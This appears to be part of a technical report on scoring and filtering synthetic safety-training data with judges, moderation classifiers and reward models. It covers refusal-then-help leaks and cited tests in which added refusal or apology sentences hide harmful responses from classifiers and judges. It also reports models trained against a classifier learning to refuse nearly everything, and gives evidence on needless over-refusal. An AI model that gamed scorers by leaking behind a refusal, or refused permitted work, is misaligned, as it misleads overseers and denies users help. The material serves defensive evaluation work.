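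| Classifier | Average F1 on seven sets | F1 on reasoning models' output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 67.5 | 59.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 83.9 | 84.0 |

Qwen3Guard's average uses whichever of the strict and loose readings did better on each set. A developer filtering unlabelled data couldn't tell which one that was, but the 

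choice makes little difference. The average is 83.6 with the strict reading throughout and 82.4 with the loose one.

Meta reports a much higher F1 of 93.9 for Llama Guard 3 on responses in its own English test set. Meta cautions in the model card that a classifier should do better on data labelled under its own policy. A developer whose policy differs from Meta's should expect an F1 closer to the lower figure.

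F1 also depends on the share of texts that are unsafe. On Meta's test set, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 93.9, catching 93.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagging 4.0% of safe ones. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 candidates, 500 of them bad, it would reject about 465 bad examples and 380 good ones, and its F1 would fall to about 69. It would still be a useful filter, because only 0.4% of the examples it kept would be bad.

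Even results on the same dataset can be hard to compare. The Qwen3Guard report gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 45.2 on a dataset called SafeRLHF, while Lek and colleagues give it 88.6 on a dataset of the same name. WildGuard scores 64.2 in the first paper and 92.4 in the second. The two teams must have prepared the data differently, and the resulting differences in score are far larger than the gap between most classifiers. A few hundred of the developer's own candidates, labelled by hand, would be a better guide than either table.

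### Classifiers from 2026

Lek and colleagues built a classifier, LLaDA-Guard, that reverses the usual question. Rather than asking which label fits the response, it estimates how probable the response would be under each label:

*s* = log *p*(response | prompt, unsafe) − log *p*(response | prompt, safe)

A positive *s* means "unsafe" explains the text better. To estimate the two probabilities, the model hides some of the response's words and measures how well it can fill them in when the response is labeled safe and when it is labeled unsafe. This is meant to make the score depend on the whole response rather than on a few alarming words.

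LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 across all of Lek and colleagues' test sets, but half of those sets contained only prompts. On the three sets with responses, WildGuard had the highest average F1 at 90.4, followed by Qwen3Guard at 89.5 and LLaDA-Guard at 89.3. Lek and colleagues also measured how often the prompt improperly changed a model's verdict on a response. It changed about 30% of verdicts by WildGuard and several other models, but 6% of those by LLaDA-Guard. A filter with this fault could discard a good refusal because the request was harmful.

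Other new classifiers work more like judges. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA, includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy supplied by the developer and reasons before giving a label. It also includes IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which takes the developer's criteria and can run with or without reasoning. The comparison covers only prompts, so it is little help in choosing a filter for responses. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents a guard that also reasons before labeling, and that handles images, video and audio as well as text. Reasoning takes more computation, but a slow classifier is less of a problem when filtering a dataset than in a live product.

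*PGuard* (2026) describes an arrangement that uses less compute, in which a fast classifier checks everything and passes only flagged content to a slower reasoning model. It also has a separate cut-off for each harm category, and separate settings for prompts and responses. In a filter, this arrangement would recover good examples that the fast classifier wrongly flagged. It couldn't catch bad examples that the fast classifier missed, because the slower model would never receive them. A developer more worried about accepting bad examples than rejecting good ones should set the fast classifier's cut-off low enough to flag anything doubtful.

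### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Classifiers learn from labels on single texts, while reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled with which one a person or a model preferred. The usual reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, *r*, for a prompt and response. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response gets a higher *r*.

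Lambert derives the training rule from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A 1-point lead raises it to 73%, a 2-point lead to 88%, and a 3-point lead to 95%. The training penalty for each pair is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the formula gives to the choice actually made. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

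The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the model could even add a different constant for each prompt and fit the training data equally well. For instance, it could score every response about gardening 3 points higher than it would on a common scale, and no comparison in the training data would correct it. The scores rank answers to the same prompt, but they have no fixed zero across prompts.

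### One cut-off for different prompts

This is a problem when a filter applies one cut-off to the whole dataset. In the example below, the reward model orders each pair correctly.

| Prompt | Response | Score | Should pass? | Result with a cut-off of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill weeds? | Useful advice | 4.0 | Yes | Kept |
| How can I kill weeds? | Needless refusal | 2.5 | No | Kept |
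| What are the most effective strategies of car thieves? | Safe overview | 1.0 | Yes | Rejected |
| What are the most effective strategies of car thieves? | Working procedure | −1.5 | No | Rejected |

The filter wrongly keeps a refusal to discuss weeds and drops the safe overview of car theft. No cut-off would fix both errors, because the refusal has a higher score than the overview. If the reward model had scored both car-theft responses 3 points higher, the ranking of responses to each prompt would have stayed the same, but a cut-off of 3 would have sorted all four responses correctly.

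A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so its scores on different prompts are probably less arbitrary than the formula allows, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are comparable. Some reward models avoid this problem by learning from absolute labels. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from correctness labels and output the probability that a response is correct. OpenAI's safety score for safe completions likewise measures each response against a policy. A single cut-off makes sense for these models if the labels mean the same thing across prompts.

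With an ordinary reward model, a developer could instead score a standard refusal for each prompt and subtract that score from each candidate's score. This cancels out the constant for that prompt and leaves how much higher or lower the model scores each candidate than the refusal. The developer still needs to know whether refusing is the right response to the prompt.

### Choosing the best of several responses

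Best-of-*n* selection compares only responses to the same prompt. The generator writes *n* responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, because selection is noisy with too few.

Lambert contrasts choosing the best response to each prompt with choosing the highest scores overall, using an example with five prompts and four responses to each. The first method keeps one response per prompt. The second takes the five highest scores, which include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where the best response scores only 0.6. He warns that the second method can favour easy prompts. In safety data, these are likely to be the plainly harmless and plainly dangerous requests, so the filter would lose the ambiguous ones, from which a model can learn the most.

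Best-of-*n* has the opposite weakness, because it keeps a response to every prompt even when every candidate is bad. Suppose a generator gives bad responses to a certain kind of prompt 90% of the time and its errors are independent. All ten candidates will then be bad for about 35% of those prompts (0.9¹⁰), and even a perfect reward model would select a bad one.

An absolute cut-off can reject the whole group. The two methods therefore work well together. A classifier or judge first removes anything unsafe, and then a reward model chooses among the rest.

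### What a reward model may prefer

A general reward model predicts which response people would prefer, not which one follows a safety policy. It learns any feature that correlates with people's preferences. For example, when OpenAI's annotators favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, a reward model trained on their choices would have learned to score those replies higher. If annotators tended to prefer long, hedged or apologetic responses, the model would score those higher too.

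Lambert lists several benchmarks for reward models, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. He reports that prompted judges tend to do worse on such benchmarks than trained reward models, yet developers use judges widely in training. Benchmark rank may therefore be a poor guide to usefulness. The benchmarks also mainly test whether a reward model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt, so a good result doesn't justify using one score cut-off for all prompts.

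A developer can measure these preferences by taking responses that people have already approved, writing a longer version of each that adds nothing new, and comparing the two scores. The same test works for an added apology or warning. The difference in scores is meaningful because both versions answer the same prompt. If an extra apology raised the score by 1.5 points, for example, it could easily determine which candidate scores highest.

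Such faults matter more as selection gets harsher. For example, if a reward model badly overrates 2% of candidates, perhaps because they are bad answers written in a reassuring tone, and an overrated candidate always wins, then the filter will select an overrated candidate for about 8% of prompts when there are 4 candidates per prompt, and for about 45% when there are 30. These numbers are illustrative, and real errors are rarely so regular, but in general, adding candidates gives the filter more good responses to choose from while also making it more likely that at least one is badly overrated.

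Reinforcement learning optimizes for a classifier's score even more strongly than filtering does. When Qwen3Guard rewarded a model only for responses that its classifier labeled safe, the model learned to refuse nearly everything.

### Adding a second score for refusals

Some developers correct a reward model by pairing it with a scorer that has a different fault. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small reasoning model with separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, they averaged a score from Skywork, a general reward model, with one from GPT-5-mini, which they prompted to judge whether the response was a refusal.

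According to the paper's appendix, the Skywork score encourages helpful answers, while the GPT-5-mini score encourages the model not to refuse. The second score is useful because a general reward model may rate a polite, well-written refusal above a clumsy answer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the reward model gives the refusal 0.6 and the answer 0.5, while the refusal judge gives them 0 and 1. The averages are 0.30 and 0.75, so the answer wins. A developer who averages real scores has to put them on similar scales first, or the score with the wider range will dominate.

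One of the GPT-5-mini judge prompts scores responses for refusal, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a response that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user. A response that withholds the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative gets a 2. That small penalty is reasonable on a harmless prompt, but on a dual-use prompt, such as the one about car thieves, it would count against the safe completion that the policy calls for. A filter should therefore apply this judge only to prompts that should get a full answer.

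For harmful prompts, Kim and Kumar rewarded the model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe answer. They hoped that considering the dangerous reading of a request would make the model better at recognising harmless requests. In an early version that applied the combined reward to the whole text, the reasoning grew far more harmful than necessary, even though they had capped the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved the problem.

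Kim and Kumar's final model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts, against 0.892 for a model trained without the reward for harmful reasoning. On harmless prompts, both models were trained with the same two scores, one from a refusal judge and one from a reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the refusal judge contributed. Kim and Kumar used these scores to train a model directly rather than to filter examples. A filter could use both scores without averaging them, by first discarding refusals of harmless prompts and then using the reward model to choose among the remaining answers.

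### Weighting examples instead of discarding them

In an early experiment, *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024) used an outside scorer to adjust how much a model learned from each example. The open model Mixtral answered adversarial prompts, criticised its own answers and rewrote them. The experiment paired each original with its revision and assumed the revision was better. The scorer, GPT-3.5, then labelled each response safe (1) or unsafe (0). Gallego calls GPT-3.5 a reward model, though it was a prompted judge.

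About 18% of the revisions failed the safety check. Direct preference optimization, the method that Gallego adapted, trains a model on pairs by making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. Ordinarily, it would treat those failed revisions as good examples. The refined version gives each pair a weight τ, the probability that the revision really is better, and uses the loss

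−[τ log *P* + (1 − τ) log(1 − *P*)]

Here *P* is the probability that the model in training implicitly assigns to the revision being better. The model learns to prefer the revision when τ = 1, to prefer the original when τ = 0, and to treat them as equal when τ = 0.5.

Gallego gives two ways to calculate τ from the scores. One divides the revision's score by the sum of both scores, and the other sets τ to 1 if the revision scores higher and to 0 otherwise. If the scores are labels of 0 and 1 and both responses are unsafe, both score 0. The first method then divides by zero, and the second teaches the model to prefer the original, although it is no safer. A plain filter would drop such a pair.

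Ordinary fine-tuning on the revisions gave Zephyr a safety score of 0.40, and filtering them first raised it to 0.63. Direct preference optimization reached 0.86, and the refined version reached 0.96. But on 61 harmless prompts, the filtered model scored 0.72 for honesty, against 0.85 without the filter. The refined method also scored 0.85, perhaps because it didn't simply discard examples. GPT-3.5 supplied both the training scores and the final safety scores, so the safety gains may be partly an improvement at producing responses that GPT-3.5 scores highly.

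### Choosing a scorer

| Scorer | Suited to | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Unusual policies, safe completions and other cases where the right response depends on detailed rules | Highest, because a large model reads the policy and often writes out its reasoning for every example | Applies its own idea of safety instead of the written policy |
| Moderation classifier | A first check for clear harm in large datasets, and for refusals if it has a refusal label | Low, because a small model can give a score from a single output token | Enforces the policy it learned in training, and passes needless refusals if it labels only harm |
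| Reward model | Choosing the most helpful of several safe responses to the same prompt | Low for each response, but best-of-*n* needs many responses, and training a new reward model needs many comparisons | Gives scores that don't compare across prompts, and rewards style over substance |

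## Refusals and safe completions that pass while leaking harmful content

Judges, moderation classifiers and reward models can all accept a response that looks safe but leaks harmful content. These false accepts do damage because training on them teaches a model to refuse politely and then give dangerous help.

### Four kinds of leak

Every response in this table breaks a hypothetical policy that bans instructions for making tea but allows a general description of how people make it.

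| Kind of leak | Stand-in example |
|---|---|
| Refusal followed by help | "I can't help you make tea. You'd boil the water, pour it over the leaves and wait four minutes." |
| Warning wrapped round full instructions | "Tea can scald, so this is for information only. Boil the water, pour it over the leaves and wait four minutes. Please don't try it." |
| Safe completion that is too specific | "People steep leaves in hot water, usually two grams per cup at 95°C for four minutes." |
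| Clean answer after harmful reasoning | The reasoning works out the water, leaves and timing in full, and the answer is "Sorry, I can't help with that." |

Researchers' labelling rules mostly agree that a response isn't safe if it refuses and then gives harmful help, or gives that help with a warning. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) calls a disclaimer followed by the requested content "safety-washed compliance" and counts it as compliance. Under the rules in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), one usable step makes a response harmful, even if the response also includes a warning or refusal.

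A judge prompt can easily fail to specify how to label a response that refuses and then gives harmful help. Of the five judge prompts in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), one explicitly instructs the judge to count harmful content even when it comes with caveats or disclaimers. Another, shorter prompt instructs the judge to answer "yes" if the response gives harmful assistance and "no" if it refuses, redirects or is too vague. A refusal followed by harmful help meets both conditions, and the shorter prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

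It is harder to define when a safe completion leaks too much, because specificity is a matter of degree. In the tea example, the leak differs from an acceptable overview by three numbers. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts a response that declines and then offers general principles as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

These leaks probably do less damage than full instructions. Yuan and colleagues graded the severity of unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk. They compared o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which it trained to give safe completions. Among each model's unsafe responses, 42.7% of o3's were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, but a controlled comparison on a broader set of prompts found a difference in the same direction. A severity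 grade would help a developer decide which leaks to review first.

Models can often produce harmful reasoning before a safe answer. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model responded to harmful prompts from two test sets, and GPT-4o labelled the reasoning and the answer separately. Unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer in 25.2% of responses on one set and 15.0% on the other. Only 1.3% of responses on the first set had safe reasoning before an unsafe answer. A generator with stronger safety training would probably produce harmful reasoning before a safe answer less often.

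### Refusal and harm are separate questions

"Is this a refusal?" asks what the response does with the request. "Is this harmful?" asks what a reader could do with the text. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Not harmful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Genuine refusal | Leak |
| Doesn't refuse | Ordinary answer or safe completion | Plain compliance, or a safe completion that is too specific |

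For dangerous prompts, a filter that checks only for refusal keeps every response that refuses, including those that then give harmful help. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator writes 900 genuine refusals, 60 responses that give instructions without refusing, and 40 that refuse and then help anyway. A perfect refusal detector would reject the 60 and keep the 40. This would remove most of the harmful examples, but the remaining 40 would teach the model to refuse and help in the same response.

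The crudest version of this filter searches for stock refusal phrases. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) points out that this search fails when a refusal continues with "but" or "however" and then supplies the harmful content.

The prompt alone also can't show whether a response is harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models, and at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Classifiers given the response reached an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.885, while those given only the prompt reached between 0.05 and 0.51.

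Classifiers in the same study reached about 85–95% of their full score after reading only a third of the response. This helps with stopping harmful responses early, but it also means that most harmful responses in such a test set can be recognized near the start. A classifier could score well on them and still often miss responses that start with a refusal and turn harmful later.

### What classifiers learn from their training data

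Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced some missed leaks to the classifiers' training data. They counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the source of WildGuard's separate labels for refusal and harm, and in GR-Train, the training set for GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons before it gives a label.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
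|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

WildGuardMix has no examples of refusals that leak harmful content, and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train are labeled harmful. This is probably because developers of such datasets often get unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without safety training, which tend to comply.

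A classifier can do well on this data without learning much about harm. A rule that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would match 89% of these WildGuardMix labels and 93% of those in GR-Train. Training pushes a classifier toward that rule, which mislabels refusals that leak harmful content as unharmful.

Feng and colleagues tested whether classifiers had learned to treat a refusal as a sign that a response is harmless. They used the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix. To each response they added each of three refusal sentences in turn, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and ran the classifier again. They counted a failure if any of the three changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. They also tried three control sentences that contained no refusal, to measure how often adding any text would change the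 verdict in the same way.

| Classifier | Failures with refusal wording | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 5.6% | 5.3% |
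| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 responses, including the roughly one third that WildGuard had missed before any refusal sentence was added. The refusal wording therefore hid a larger share, 56%, of the harmful responses WildGuard had originally caught. However, the 37.7% figure comes from three attempts per response. A single refusal sentence changed the verdict on 26.5% on average, which is a better guide to what one refusal in a generated example might do.

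The two Nemotron classifiers stayed close to their controls. Their training data came from or built on Aegis2, which includes 5,200 generated safe responses that go beyond refusing by offering other help, explaining the harm or redirecting the conversation. Many safe responses in the training data therefore lack a standard refusal, which makes refusal wording a less reliable predictor of the label.

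This comparison fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the classifiers also differ in base model and size. Feng and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to train the same classifier on the original data and on a corrected version. For someone training their own classifier, the natural correction is to add more varied safe responses, along with refusals that leak harmful content and are labelled harmful.

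A developer wouldn't have learned any of this from an ordinary benchmark score. On the unmodified test set, WildGuard had an F1 of 75.9, slightly above the two Nemotron classifiers at 74.0 and 73.4.

Labeling refusal and harm separately helps less than it might, because refusal wording can affect both labels. When an added sentence changed WildGuard's harm label, it also changed the refusal label 62% of the time, compared with 19% for the larger Qwen3Guard. The labels are therefore partly independent, but a developer can't rely on the harm label to be correct when a response is labeled a refusal.

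### Repairing a classifier

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the fault without retraining. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons responsible for the wrong verdicts. The search used up to 300 cases in which refusal wording had changed the verdict, plus 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses whose labels should stay the same. They then permanently switched off those heads and neurons.

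Across seven classifiers, excluding the two Nemotron models that hardly needed the repair, the mean failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, and its F1 on unmodified responses rose slightly. The repair also reduced the mean failure rate on two other test sets, from 20.4% to 4.1% and from 17.0% to 4.0%.

The method worked less well for GuardReasoner, whose smaller version still failed on 11.7% of responses and lost more than two points of F1. The smallest Qwen3Guard's recall of ordinary harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. Among the five classifiers with a refusal label, average recall of genuine refusals fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. Switching off neurons alone eliminated WildGuard's failures in the main test but cut its F1 to 41.6, so a developer who tries this also has to check ordinary performance.

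The repair requires access to the classifier's weights, so it can't be applied to a classifier available only as an online service. It also addresses only one of several faults, and the repaired WildGuard still missed 28% of harmful responses that had no added refusal. The test leaks are artificial because they were made by adding a stock sentence to a harmful response. That sentence is easier to separate from the harmful content than a refusal the generator wrote as part of the same text. Nobody has shown that the repair helps with safe completions that are too specific.

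### Style and apologies

Surface features other than refusal wording also affect verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether four moderation classifiers gave the same verdict when only the style of a response changed. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each in three everyday styles. People who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had almost no effect on whether a response was harmful.

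A classifier from the HarmBench project changed the most: in one style, the share of harmful responses it missed rose from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma's share rose from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12, while Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses but flagged more harmless ones. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful responses, so the largest rise amounts to 12 responses. Another style, the bulleted list, made all four classifiers slightly more accurate overall.

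A generator usually writes in a consistent style, and its filter may handle that style badly. A filter error rate measured on short lists may not apply to a generator that answers in long narrative paragraphs.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) studied general models used as judges. Annotators who specialise in safety wrote 576 prompts on five subjects, including self-harm and misinformation. Several models' answers to these prompts formed 2,303 pairs, and three people compared the safety of the two responses in each pair. Eleven judge models then did the same task.

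One test paired a response with a copy of itself that opened with an apology. Both versions had the same substance, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy was 97 points out of a possible 100. Most of the other judges also favored the apologetic copy, although Command R preferred the version without the apology and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

In the other test, which was closer to normal use, judges compared responses from two different models, before and after an apology was added to every response from one of them. The judges' preference for the apologetic model rose by up to 15 percentage points, and nine of the eleven judges shifted by more than two points in one direction or the other. The effect is smaller than with responses that are identical except for the apology, because judges can also base their preference on differences in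 substance.

All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these effect sizes describe older models. The method is still useful because it revealed a problem that measuring agreement with human annotators had hidden. Larger judges generally agreed with the annotators more often but weren't reliably less sensitive to apologies. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge that looks for apologies will agree with the annotators without having to recognize harmful content.

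This preference matters most when a filter picks the best of several candidates, because the judge may choose an apologetic response that leaks harmful content over a plain, harmless overview. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains a particular kind of harmful content, but they didn't test the idea.

Other scorers resist some of these changes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined Jev, a commercial judge that answers one fixed yes-or-no question with a probability. Adding a claim of safety to a harmful response rarely changed Jev's verdict, but Jev still confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses from WildGuardTest. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. A second classifier therefore catches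 fewer of the first one's misses than their separate error rates would suggest.

### Checks for leaks

The simplest precaution is to record separate labels for harm and refusal. The harm question should come first, with an instruction that a response containing usable help counts as harmful even if it also apologizes, warns or refuses. An example labelled both "refuses" and "harmful" is a leak that the filter has caught. Researchers already ask about harm first when labelling responses, as in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, but no one has directly compared this order with the opposite one. WildGuard's failures show that separate labels aren't enough if the harm label depends on refusal wording.

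The pipeline needs a rule for responses that the judge doesn't label. In *SomaliBench Eval*, a Claude judge declined to assess 34 of 800 responses, and the researchers labelled those by hand. A program that treats a missing label as "not harmful" would accept the responses harmful enough to make the judge refuse.

A developer can take each response that passed as a refusal or safe completion, delete the sentences that only apologise, decline or warn, and run the same scorer again on what is left. If nothing is left, the response was a plain refusal. If the verdict changes from unharmful to harmful, a person reviews the example. Deleting an ordinary sentence from the same responses gives a baseline for how often any edit changes the verdict.

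This check reverses what Feng and colleagues did, so their results make it reasonable, but it hasn't been tested as a filter. Deleting a warning can also make a harmless explanation read like advice, so a changed verdict should lead to review rather than automatic rejection. The check can't find harm that the scorer would miss in plain text, and it does little to catch a safe completion whose only fault is too much detail.

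Examples with reasoning divide naturally into the reasoning and the answer, which can be judged separately. Yun and colleagues scored the safety of each part from 1 to 5 and used the lower score for the whole example. If the reasoning scores 1 and the answer scores 5, the example gets a 1, whereas an average would give it a 3. They used these scores for preference training rather than to filter examples, and the trained models became safer in both their reasoning and their answers.

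A judge may miss problems when it reads a complete response at once. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, had a judge assess only the final answers of a small reasoning model, and then the complete responses in a single call. The judge found 16.6% of the answers unsafe but only 15.4% of the complete responses, even though the complete responses include those answers. Part of the gap may come from responses that never reached an answer, which the first figure leaves out. Still, showing a judge more text won't necessarily make it stricter.

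Scorers judge a model's reasoning less accurately than its answers. Yun and colleagues compared six scorers' judgments of 100 responses with labels from five people, and accuracy was 5 to 24 percentage points lower on reasoning. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 90% on answers and 85% on reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 moderation classifiers on 5,000 examples and found that most did worst on reasoning. WildGuard's F1 was 69.9 on answers and 59.6 on reasoning.

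A more ambitious approach is to judge each sentence of an answer separately. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) gives a prompt that has a model label every sentence as harmful or harmless, so that a remark about the law can pass while the instructions after it fail. But when *TRACE* also asked classifiers to quote the passage behind each verdict, the best had an F1 below 15% for the words it picked out. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which labels reasoning sentence by sentence, found that existing detectors got much worse as the labels became finer, though fine-tuning helped considerably.

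Scoring each paragraph is probably better than scoring each sentence for now, because a procedure can spread over several sentences that look harmless alone. Splitting a response into more parts also causes more false rejections. As a hypothetical example, if a scorer wrongly flags 3% of harmless parts and its errors are independent, a filter that rejects an example when any of five parts fails will discard about 14% of good examples. A part-by-part check should therefore supplement the verdict on the whole response, and a person should settle disagreements between the two.

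**A test set of known leaks** is the check with the best evidence behind it. Feng and colleagues used an artificial test set to expose a fault that F1 had not revealed. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* takes a similar approach with natural responses. It compares several detectors on 600 responses from its own experiments, each labeled by two people, before choosing a detector.

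For a safety filter, the test set should contain leaks of all four kinds, preferably ones that people found in the generator's own output. Each leak needs a close match that ought to pass, such as the same refusal without the help or the same overview without the numbers. Otherwise, a scorer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The developer should report the share of leaks caught for each kind separately, and repeat the test whenever the scorer or its prompt changes.

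## Helpful answers and difficult prompts lost to the filter

Each extra check for leaks can also reject good examples. Often this removes only one answer, because another candidate for the same prompt passes. If no candidate passes, the prompt drops out of the training set. This coverage loss mostly affects prompts that are hard for the generator or the scorer.

### Why scorers reject good answers

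The simplest cause of these losses is an alarming word in a harmless context. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a moderation classifier that wrongly flagged harmless prompts containing "charge", "punish" or "burn it down". *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. A useful answer to such a question will probably repeat the word, so the filter may reject the response as well as the prompt.

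Some classifiers flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts contain several phrases typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides new instructions in the text a model reads. In tests by Lek and colleagues, IBM's Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one such phrase and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Each group had only a little over 100 prompts, so the 10.6% rate amounts to 12 false alarms.

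A harmful prompt can also make a classifier judge a harmless response as harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, compares a leading classifier's verdicts on responses with and without the prompt. The classifier was more likely to call a response harmful when the prompt was harmful, regardless of what the response said. A developer could reclassify rejected responses without their prompts and send those whose verdict changes to a person. The second verdict shouldn't be final, because a response like "Yes, that would work" seems harmless on its own but may endorse a harmful plan in the prompt.

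Other false rejects happen because the classifier's harm categories don't match the developer's policy. *Safety for Whom?* points out that Llama Guard 3's elections category covers only "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes". Suppose a developer wants a civics tutor that explains how elections work but refuses to write propaganda. The category doesn't cover propaganda, so the classifier could pass it. The classifier could also reject an answer that quotes a myth about postal voting to correct it. Moving the cut-off can't fix both errors, because the category and the policy describe different kinds of harm.

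Dual-use requests are hard to score even when the categories match. Yuan and colleagues argue that a strict choice between complying and refusing is a poor fit for biology and cybersecurity, because a model can often answer safely at a high level. A scorer trained on examples of full compliance and full refusal may have learned little about the answers in between. Models also refuse needlessly when they write responses. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found numerous such refusals in biology scenarios on which models disagreed strongly.

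### Advice in regulated fields

Scorers also disagree about advice on subjects such as finance, where the law restricts who may give it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on two groups of requests. The first group had 300 requests for regulated advice or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. The second had 56 requests involving violence, self-harm, crime and other more obvious harms. GPT-4o-mini answered every request, and each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

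The researchers measured both raw agreement, which is the share of verdicts that match, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one label is much more common than the other. If two judges each mark five of 100 responses unsafe, with no overlap, their raw agreement is 90% but alpha is about −0.05.

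These are the results for the English responses:

| Question to the judge | Regulated advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and other plain harms: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
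| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on whether regulated advice was safe no more than chance would predict, and this is the most important judgment for a filter. Much of the disagreement probably came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Each of the six judges is in a third of all pairs of judges, so if the other five had called every response safe, Haiku alone could have lowered agreement to 74% by marking 79% of the responses unsafe.

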